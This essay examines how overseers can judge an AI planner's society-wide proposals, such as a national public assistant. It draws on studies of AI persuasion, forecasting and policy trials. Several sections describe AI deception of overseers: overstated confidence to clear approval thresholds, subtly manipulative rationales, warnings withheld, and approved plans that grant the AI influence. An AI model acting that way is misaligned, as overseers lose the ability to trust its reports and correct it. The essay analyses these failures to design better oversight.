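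Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the original results. The bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how strong that effect is.

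Other evidence shows that the problem is real. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings pleased customers but served them badly. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The same paper cites Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' finding that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. This suggests that a ministry's AI might propose whatever the minister already thinks, and she may find it hard to recognise this as flattery.

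### How persuasive is AI?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where these methods made models more persuasive, they systematically reduced accuracy.

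That resembles the negative correlation in the table, though the accuracy of a model's claims isn't the same as the quality of a plan. The researchers had also set out to make the models persuasive. Training an AI on approval also pushes it to be persuasive, even if no one intends that.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

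The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their past conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent about 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to send 54.

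The AI seems to have won largely by making more claims. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

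The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7p.

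These participants were members of the public who typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. An official reviewing the public assistant would have weeks, a staff and a document she could reread, so the effect on her might be much smaller. But she would also have to judge claims about year ten, which are harder to check than most claims about current policy. The experiments didn't test whether officials approve worse plans when an AI argues for them.

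### Do explanations make people more careful?

The case for judging plans by their stated reasons assumes that reasons help people spot bad advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people judge the tone of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

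Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got better results in 2023, in five experiments where 731 people solved mazes with AI help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people relied less on wrong answers. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed the research and argued that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice.

A 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues fits this view. In it, 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

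A person can check a route through a maze by tracing it with a finger, but an official has no similar way to check a claim that citizens will still argue about politics unaided in ten years. The assistant's rationale should help her judge claims that can be checked, such as those about costs and published studies. For claims that nobody can check, a fluent rationale may only make her more willing to say yes. A contradiction in the rationale is a useful warning, but training the assistant on her approval would tend to remove the contradictions without necessarily removing the mistakes behind them.

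### When approval depends on stated confidence

An overseer who distrusts an AI's written arguments might instead approve a plan only if the AI says the plan is at least 90% likely to meet its aims. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that an AI that gains from approval will often have reason to overstate this probability.

Let p be the true chance of success, as far as the AI can tell, and r the chance it states. Its training penalises a misstatement by C × (r − p)² and rewards approval by A. An honest AI whose plan falls below the threshold t gets nothing. If it states exactly t instead, it gets A − C × (t − p)². It therefore gains by exaggerating whenever

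A > C × (t − p)²

Suppose that C is 1, A is 0.04 and the threshold is 90%. If a plan has an 80% chance of success, the AI loses 0.01 by exaggerating and gains 0.04. The gain exceeds the loss for every plan whose true chance is between 70% and 90%, so the overseer sees 90% whether the true chance is 71% or 89%.

She can sometimes correct for this by setting the threshold higher than she needs. If she needs a 70% chance, demanding 90% lets through exactly the plans she wants. But if she needs 90%, she would have to demand 110%, which is impossible. The correction works only if A/C is no more than the square of the difference between 100% and the chance she needs. That limit is 0.09 if she needs 70% and 0.01 if she needs 90%, so it is strictest when she most wants to be sure. She also has to know how much the AI gains from approval, and the gain has to be the same for every plan.

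She could avoid a sharp threshold by approving each plan at random, with a probability equal to the AI's stated confidence. With the same values of A and C, the AI would then overstate its confidence by only two percentage points. But few governments would choose reforms at random, and a plan with a 30% chance of success would go ahead about a third of the time.

The trilemma in the title is that an AI can't always propose the best plan, state its true confidence and get approval if some of the best plans fall below the approval threshold. It can do any two of these. An honest AI that wants approval can propose something less ambitious, such as an assistant that summarises only the pension debate. A government might welcome that, but it would never hear about some of the better, riskier plans.

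To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, write up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words. A program then selected the answer with the best combination of accurate confidence and a bonus for clearing the threshold. Without the bonus, selecting from 32 answers halved the error in the model's confidence. With a large bonus, the error was 41% higher than without one. When the threshold was 70%, the selected answer's confidence was at or just above it for 66% of the questions that the model got right less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% without selection.

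Two other open models gave similar results. But the researchers wrote the incentive into the selection program themselves and didn't train any model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a trained AI would exaggerate.

The theorem makes this rule look better than it is, because it assumes that training penalises the AI for inaccurate confidence. Judging that accuracy normally requires results, which never affect the AI's reward under the rule. If C is 0, the AI loses no reward by stating whatever figure gets its plan approved. The overseer can still mark down figures that look too high to her in advance, but an AI trained to win approval will learn which figures those are.

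### When the approved plan is the danger

Karnofsky's response to the worry about oversold plans, according to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, is that an AI can make its proposals look better than they are without having the kind of inclination that leads to AI escaping human control. Byrnes tentatively agrees. He expects the AI's explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and even to turn into disinformation where auditors can't check. But he considers this much less bad than an AI manipulating its auditors into helping it escape.

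The answer works well for the cheaper laser sensors in Byrnes's example. If auditors approve an overrated design, the company loses some money and discovers the mistake when the sensor fails. The answer works less well for the public assistant, because the approved plan can itself cause harm, even if the AI never escapes or breaks a rule.

Suppose a plan among the 1,000 drafts needs a quality of at least 1 to do more good than harm. If s is 1, about 4% of the winning plans would be harmful. If s is 3, about half of them would be, and their ratings would be even higher. An AI that only sought high ratings could produce this result.

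Overselling a plan is also harder to distinguish from gaining power when the plan gives an AI power. The assistant would eventually summarise politics for 50 million people. An AI that wanted influence over them wouldn't need to trick an auditor into letting it out, because her approval would give it that influence openly. Byrnes adds that learning to predict auditors' reactions might give an AI a more general ability to manipulate people. The assistant's readers would have less time and help than the auditor to resist manipulation.

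So Karnofsky's answer holds for plans that a government can undo cheaply. For the rest, an overseer needs some protection against persuasion itself.

### Making a bad plan harder to sell

One protection is to have a second AI argue against the plan. Debate had mixed effects on judges' accuracy, but the persuasion experiments suggest another reason to try it. If making many claims sways people whether or not the claims are accurate, an opponent with equal space can at least make as many. In a 2023 fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's mistakes when it argued both for and against a claim, though they did no better than people with a search engine.

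The assistant's overseer might still end up with two sets of claims she can't check. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies that supply persuasive AI could influence such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A ministry should therefore get the two advocates from different developers, particularly if one of those developers would run the assistant.

The ministry could directly reduce the spread of persuasiveness with a plain format that limits every plan to the same length and number of claims, requires a source for each claim, and bans stories about individual citizens. In the example with 1,000 drafts, reducing that spread, s, from 3 to 1.5 would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.02 to 1.80. But limits also remove useful information. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, participants' ratings of how much they had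 learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. An AI limited to 12 claims will also tend to choose 12 that favour its plan, so the format should require it to state who would lose from the plan and what evidence counts against it.

Waiting might also help. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, and the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government can wait a few months before starting a ten-year plan, and officials could then rate the plan again without hearing from the AI. They may forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so they should reread the evidence before rating the plan again.

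A more thorough remedy is to have one AI make the plan and another write the rationale from the planner's design and evidence. Developers would reward the writer for how well readers could then answer questions about the plan, including its weaknesses, and never for readers' approval. This removes the planner's control over style, but the planner could still favour plans that sound attractive however they are described, such as a free service for every citizen.

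Lovén and colleagues propose a similar separation for confidence figures. A second system, the forecaster, states the plan's chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. This works if the forecaster knows everything relevant that the planner knows. If its estimates are slightly off, some plans just below the threshold will pass, and their number grows in proportion to the errors. Developers would also have to train the forecaster on results, which the rule forbids for the planner. That seems an acceptable exception as long as the forecaster proposes nothing and can't influence the events it predicts.

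An AI can also mislead an overseer by keeping quiet, even if it shares her aims. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse, but its operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. To her, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, or 49 on average, so she would let the robot continue even if it asked her to intervene. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

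The operator and the robot can avoid this if she knows that it asks only when it has found a hazard, because she will then stop the action whenever it asks. A ministry could similarly promise a full review whenever the AI reports a serious danger in its own plan. But training on approval will teach the AI to give fewer warnings, because a warned overseer is more likely to reject the plan. Developers would have to reward the warning separately, even when the overseer rejects the plan because of it.

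The overseer can also ask the AI for predictions that someone will later score. Lovén and colleagues show that the number she needs to detect exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size. If the AI says 90% each time and she accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction, she needs about 40 scored predictions to tell whether its true success rate is 90% or 70%, and about 130 to tell 90% from 80%. As with the officials' own forecasts, nobody whose ratings train the AI should see the scores.

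One plan for a whole society can contain dozens of short-term predictions, so an overseer can score an AI's accuracy even though a government won't approve 40 such plans in a decade. The overseer should choose the questions, because an AI that chose its own could build a good record on easy ones. Predictions from the same plan are weaker evidence of accuracy than the same number from different plans, since one wrong assumption about newspapers could make ten of them wrong. And an AI that predicted the assistant's first year very accurately could still exaggerate the benefits it forecast for year ten, because those forecasts would be scored too late to affect the decision.

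## How well can effects on a whole society be foreseen, and what can trials add?

An overseer can judge a plan by its foreseeable effects only if someone can foresee them. On average, people predict the results of short, well-described experiments fairly well, though they tend to overestimate the effects. There is much less evidence on how well people predict changes that take decades.

### Predicting experiments

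In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives, some financial and some not. The experts' average forecast came close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with higher rank or more citations were no more accurate than the rest. A ministry that wants a forecast would therefore do better to ask many people separately and average their answers than to look for the most eminent one.

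DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. The average forecast was again quite informative, but forecasters overestimated the effects, and expertise in the field didn't make them more accurate. Confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, whereas confident judges in Carro and colleagues' debates were right more often. A ministry should therefore check which pattern holds among its own officials before giving confident ones more weight.

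Forecasters do worse when they have to pick the best of many similar ideas. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,000 participants. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% still had a measurable effect after the four weeks. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies forecast the results no better than a model that predicted that none of the gym programmes would work.

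These results suggest that an overseer should expect wrong answers to fall by less than the ten points predicted in the public assistant's rationale. The gym study is also a reason to distrust a good result from the first few months, because most of the programmes that worked had no measurable effect after they ended.

### Forecasts checked 25 years later

Old long-range forecasts are often hard to score because many refer to circumstances, technologies or measures that have since changed, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. One of its examples, from 1975, predicts the data rate of a particular satellite system in 2000. Another, from 1980, is easier to check. It put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. Population is unusually predictable because most of the people who will be alive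 in 20 years have already been born.

The best test of political forecasts over such periods comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would change or regions break away. The table gives the average probabilities for the 25-year forecasts.

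| Forecasters | Changes that happened | Changes that didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% |

The nuclear specialists beat the other forecasters. They also beat a formula that used the actual rate at which countries went nuclear, which the forecasters didn't have. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else, and errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast with time as errors about nuclear weapons.

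This shows that some 25-year forecasts are worth having, but the test was easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they attribute the result to "easy questions in a placid period of history". Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in that time. A forecaster in 1997 could also see which countries had weapons programmes, whereas nobody knows the early signs that a country is losing the habit of arguing about politics.

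The forecasters also had an easier kind of question than the overseer, because they only had to estimate what would happen. She needs to know how the country with the assistant will differ from the same country without it, and even in 2036 she will be able to observe only one of the two.

### What officials expected and what happened

Governments have forecast the effects of their rules for decades, and researchers have later checked some of the forecasts. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared estimated and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The estimates were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. One common reason for the overestimates was that a rule reduced emissions by less than regulators had expected, so its benefits were probably smaller too.

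Later reviews by the same research organisation, Resources for the Future, looked at benefits directly. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%, underestimated six and been roughly right about six. Cato, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, presents this as bungling. The numbers also fit a milder reading, that officials are often wrong and tend to be too optimistic about what their rules will achieve.

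Impact assessments are a closer parallel to approval in advance, because a developer has to predict a project's effects before the authorities decide whether to allow it. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects, but only 488 of the predictions could be checked. It rated 383 of those, nearly four-fifths, as accurate or nearly accurate and the other 105 as inaccurate.

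That is a respectable score, but the 383 confirmed predictions make up only 44% of the total, and almost as many were impossible to check. A promise that the assistant will "support a healthy public debate" can never turn out to be wrong, so an overseer should not count it as a foreseeable effect until the AI adds a measure, a figure and a date.

Such audits are also rare. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, identifies only a handful of attempts to verify predictions. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited the economic benefits that developers had promised from coal mines in British Columbia. They note that such promises influence whether a mine goes ahead, but that hardly anyone checks them afterwards. The title indicates that these benefits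 came late and fell short of what was promised.

One suspected cause of bad predictions is that developers usually pay for their own assessments. An opinion piece, Redlands2030's *Environmental impact assessments aren't protecting the environment*, attributes the problem to vested interests and reports that assessments of large dams in the Brazilian Amazon underestimated the flooded area by 65% on average. The piece has an agenda, but the conflict of interest is real. An AI that forecasts the effects of its own plan has the same conflict, so someone else should make the forecast that the overseer relies on.

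### AI forecasters

That somebody might be another AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In late 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

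The institute adds that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast* gives this limitation more weight. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The superforecasters in the test worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that AIs partly copy the prediction-market prices the test shows them. Dominus (2026) checked this in August in *The copier line*. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it once he allowed for the 527 forecasters in the contest.

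No prediction market will price the effect of the public assistant in year ten, so the AI would have no market forecast to copy. The scores on ForecastBench also come from fairly short-term forecasts. A new system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. Some questions cover events up to ten years ahead, but the test began only in 2024, so the longest ones have yet to resolve. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters rate AI highly on questions with plenty of data and poorly on political questions with sparse data.

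Research on policy experiments is more relevant to an overseer, because it concerns the effects of doing something. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, also reports a strong correlation, but adds that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. GPT-4 was less accurate on 15 megastudies, though about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that simulated citizens may give answers that look just like those of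 real people and still react differently to a policy.

The most recent results are more impressive. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had no internet access, and the results had come out after the models' knowledge cutoff. She measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome to compare different kinds of study. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and an average error of 0.098. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

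For the assistant, these units can be converted to percentage points. When 40% of answers are wrong, the standard deviation of a single answer is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 49 percentage points, so a median error of 0.053 is 2.6 points and an average error of 0.098 is 4.8 points. If an AI could forecast the assistant's effect on the share of wrong answers that accurately, it could easily distinguish a ten-point fall from no change.

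Measured in the same units, the rationale looks optimistic. To reduce the national error rate by ten points at year five, the assistant has to reduce it by 20 points among its users, which is 0.41 standard deviations. This is about twice the typical effect in Vivalt's recent sample, which was about 0.2 standard deviations, as implied by the mean squared error of 0.040 for predicting no effect. The AI's promise could still be true, but an overseer could ask why this scheme should work so much better than most.

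Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and the models' errors were larger when their ranges were wider. An overseer could use these ranges to see which of a plan's predictions most need a trial.

The studies Vivalt used had detailed plans and measurable results, and she notes that such studies may be the easiest to forecast. Other researchers ran and reported them within a few years, and the models' forecasts were scored within months. The models also weren't rewarded for high forecasts, as an AI trained to win approval for its own plans would be. Vivalt's results therefore support using a separate forecaster, but they provide little evidence about how far to trust a planner.

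### What requiring reasons has changed

Governments have long required officials to justify decisions in advance. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Courts can send a decision back if the study is inadequate, but they can't block a project just because it is harmful. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Courts also review the reasons agencies give for their rules, and can overturn a rule if the reasons don't support it.

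This has sometimes led to better decisions. In the early 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency was considering looser limits on lead in petrol. Its analysts then found that the health benefits of much tighter limits far exceeded the costs, and in 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90%. US regulators had also scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that they hadn't explained why they didn't require airbags instead, and they issued a new rule the next year.

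Reviewing reasons can also expose a false one. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived the explanation after making the decision. The judges could see this only because they had internal records as well as the official explanation. An overseer who reads only an AI's stated reasons has no such records to check them against, so a false reason is harder to detect.

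The evidence of box-ticking is at least as strong. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the research in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008) and found little sign that the analysis had improved decisions much. By the 2010s, the final version of a full federal environmental study averaged more than 600 pages and the process took about four and a half years, partly because agencies wanted to protect themselves in court. In 2023 Congress limited most of these studies to 150 pages. A long study used to be evidence at least of effort, but it no longer is, because an AI can write 600 pages in minutes.

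Some legal scholars have argued that the fear of lawsuits makes agencies slow to issue or revise rules, though Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found only weak statistical evidence of this. Most of the evidence on either side is individual cases, because nobody can observe what the same officials would have decided if they hadn't had to explain their decisions.

Agencies can limit the burden by reserving full review for the cases that need it. The Australian National Audit Office counted 6,253 projects referred to the government under the main national environmental law, of which only 1,846 needed formal approval. A ministry could sort an AI's proposals in a similar way, but someone would have to spot the dangerous ones from a short description.

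Reviewers also have to decide how far to follow a plan's effects. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that officials assessing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage. An overseer who set the same limit would study the assistant's summaries and ignore the newspaper closures they caused.

### Acting without knowing the long run

Some philosophers doubt that foresight could ever be good enough. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that people can foresee only a tiny part of an action's effects. For example, a bandit who spares a pregnant woman may have spared an ancestor of Hitler. The usual reply is that such possibilities cancel out, because the bandit has no more reason to think that sparing her will produce a tyrant than prevent one. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for simple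 cases, but not where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. The assistant is one of these harder cases, because it could make citizens better informed but also more dependent, and either change could affect a country's politics for generations. The objection doesn't favour judging by results, because nobody will ever observe most of these effects. But it gives an overseer a reason to prefer steps that leave later generations free to change course.

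This suggests a compromise that takes small steps, as Popper advised, but doesn't share his reliance on results as the final test. The overseer approves the plan in advance, but at first only for a small part of the country. She uses the results to correct her own beliefs and to stop the programme if it does harm, but they never count towards the AI's reward.

She should write the conditions for stopping into the approval, before anyone has an interest in carrying on. Regulators sometimes do this already. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that rules often have escape hatches in case compliance costs turn out much higher than expected. For the assistant, the simplest version is a permission that expires after a fixed time unless the overseer renews it, so nobody has to admit failure to end it.

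### A trial in 40 districts

Suppose the government picks 40 districts at random, introduces the assistant in 20 of them and leaves the other 20 as they are. Half the people in each of the first 20 districts get it, as half the country would by year five, so the promised fall in wrong answers is again ten points. The government chooses whole districts because neighbours talk and read the same local paper, so people who have the assistant may affect those who don't.

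The districts would differ a little even without the assistant. Suppose that the standard deviation between them is 4 points. The difference between the averages of the two groups then has a standard error, meaning a typical error due to chance, of 4 × √(2/20), or about 1.3 points. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. They also like to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. The smallest effect that meets both standards is about 2.8 standard errors:

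2.8 × 4 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.5 points

A ten-point fall would show up clearly, but the harm that the rationale leaves out might not. Suppose researchers also test whether people can work out a political dispute without help. The results vary between districts by the same 4 points, and the share who fail grows by one point a year in the districts with the assistant.

| Year of the trial | True rise in dependence | Chance that the trial detects it |
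|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 12% |
| 2 | 2 points | 35% |
| 3 | 3 points | 66% |
| 4 | 4 points | 89% |
| 5 | 5 points | 98% |

The rise doesn't reach the 3.5-point threshold until halfway through the fourth year. During the first two years, the minister would most likely hear, accurately, that wrong answers have fallen sharply and that the trial has found no significant harm. If the same growth continued across the country for ten years, 5 million people would have lost the ability to follow a dispute by themselves.

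A finding of "no significant harm" is therefore a poor reason to expand the assistant. If the trial measures a rise of one point in the first year, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5. An overseer could reverse the burden of proof and allow expansion only when the interval excludes any rise above, say, 3 points. The measured rise would then have to be no more than about half a point. This rule would delay some harmless programmes, so it is justified only where the harm would be hard to undo.

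Adding districts would make the trial more sensitive, but it is expensive. The government would need about 250 districts in each group to detect a rise of one point, which is the whole country if each district has 100,000 people. It would be cheaper to measure the districts before the trial begins. If those earlier results explain three-quarters of the variation between districts, the remaining standard deviation falls from 4 points to 2, and the trial can detect a rise of 1.8 points. It would then probably detect the growing dependence before the end of the second year.

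The choice of districts matters too. *The connection between varying treatment effects and the well-known optimism* (2015) discusses research by Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that places that choose to take part in trials differ from others in ways related to the size of the effect. Districts that volunteered for the assistant might have unusually keen officials or good schools. Choosing districts at random from the whole country avoids this problem, if the government can make those chosen take part.

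### What the districts can't show

Some effects appear only when a programme covers the whole country. A trial in forty districts can't show how the assistant would change a national election, because the parties would still write their manifestos for voters who read newspapers. Once every voter had the assistant, the parties would start writing with its summaries in mind. A foreign government would also have much more reason to try to slant those summaries.

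Expanding a policy can change its results. In the 1980s, a randomised trial in Tennessee found that children learned more in smaller classes. The trial was too small to use up the supply of good teachers, but when California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, it had to hire thousands of inexperienced teachers, which offset part of the benefit.

A programme can also lose its effect when a different organisation runs it. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues gave randomly chosen schools an extra teacher on a short contract. Test scores rose where a charity managed the scheme but not where the government did. Similarly, the developer's best engineers would probably look after the assistant during a trial, and a ministry might run it on a smaller budget afterwards.

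Results from other countries are an even weaker guide. Eva Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 studies of development programmes, according to the interview *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). A typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100%. If summary services elsewhere had reduced wrong answers by ten points on average, a reduction of zero or 20 points in the next country would not be surprising.

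An overseer can narrow some of these gaps by expanding in stages. She might go from 20 districts to a whole region with its own parliament and newspapers, and watch one regional election before deciding about the rest of the country. That still wouldn't show what happens to children who have never known politics without the assistant. Finding that out would take a trial of at least about 20 years, and by then the assistant will be a different product.

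### How results get back into training

The compromise depends on keeping the trial's results from affecting the planner's reward, which is hard to do. One way they can affect it is through the decision to stop. If the AI needs a fresh approval every year and developers train it on the total across all years, it gains by designing a trial that won't detect dependence. Training each step separately, as MONA does, removes this incentive.

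Requests to expand a programme are a second way for results to leak into the overseer's ratings, and step-by-step training doesn't prevent it. As in the example of the 20 cities, an overseer who has seen good results will rate similar proposals more highly. If the trials miss slow harms, as the 40-district trial does for its first few years, the AI will learn to propose programmes with quick benefits and slow harms, without ever trying to deceive anyone.

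Text is a third route. Newspapers and officials will write about which programmes the government expanded, and developers will train later models on those reports. A new model could learn from them what a successful proposal looks like before anyone has rewarded it for anything. Developers could filter out reports about the trials, but a model trained without them would be a worse adviser.

These leaks show a conflict within the compromise. Results are supposed to correct the overseers, whose approval is used to train the AI, so the results will eventually affect the AI's training too. A government can weaken this link by dividing the work, as it could with the officials' forecast scores. The officials who decide whether a programme continues should see every result, but those whose ratings train the AI should learn only from trials in which the AI had no say over the districts, the measures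 or the date of the final survey. The AI would still learn indirectly from results, but only from those it had few ways to influence.

An AI planner can influence surveys about an assistant it designed, because the people who answer them have used the assistant. Researchers can reduce this influence by testing what people can do without the assistant instead of asking what they think of it, and by choosing the tests after the planner has submitted its design.
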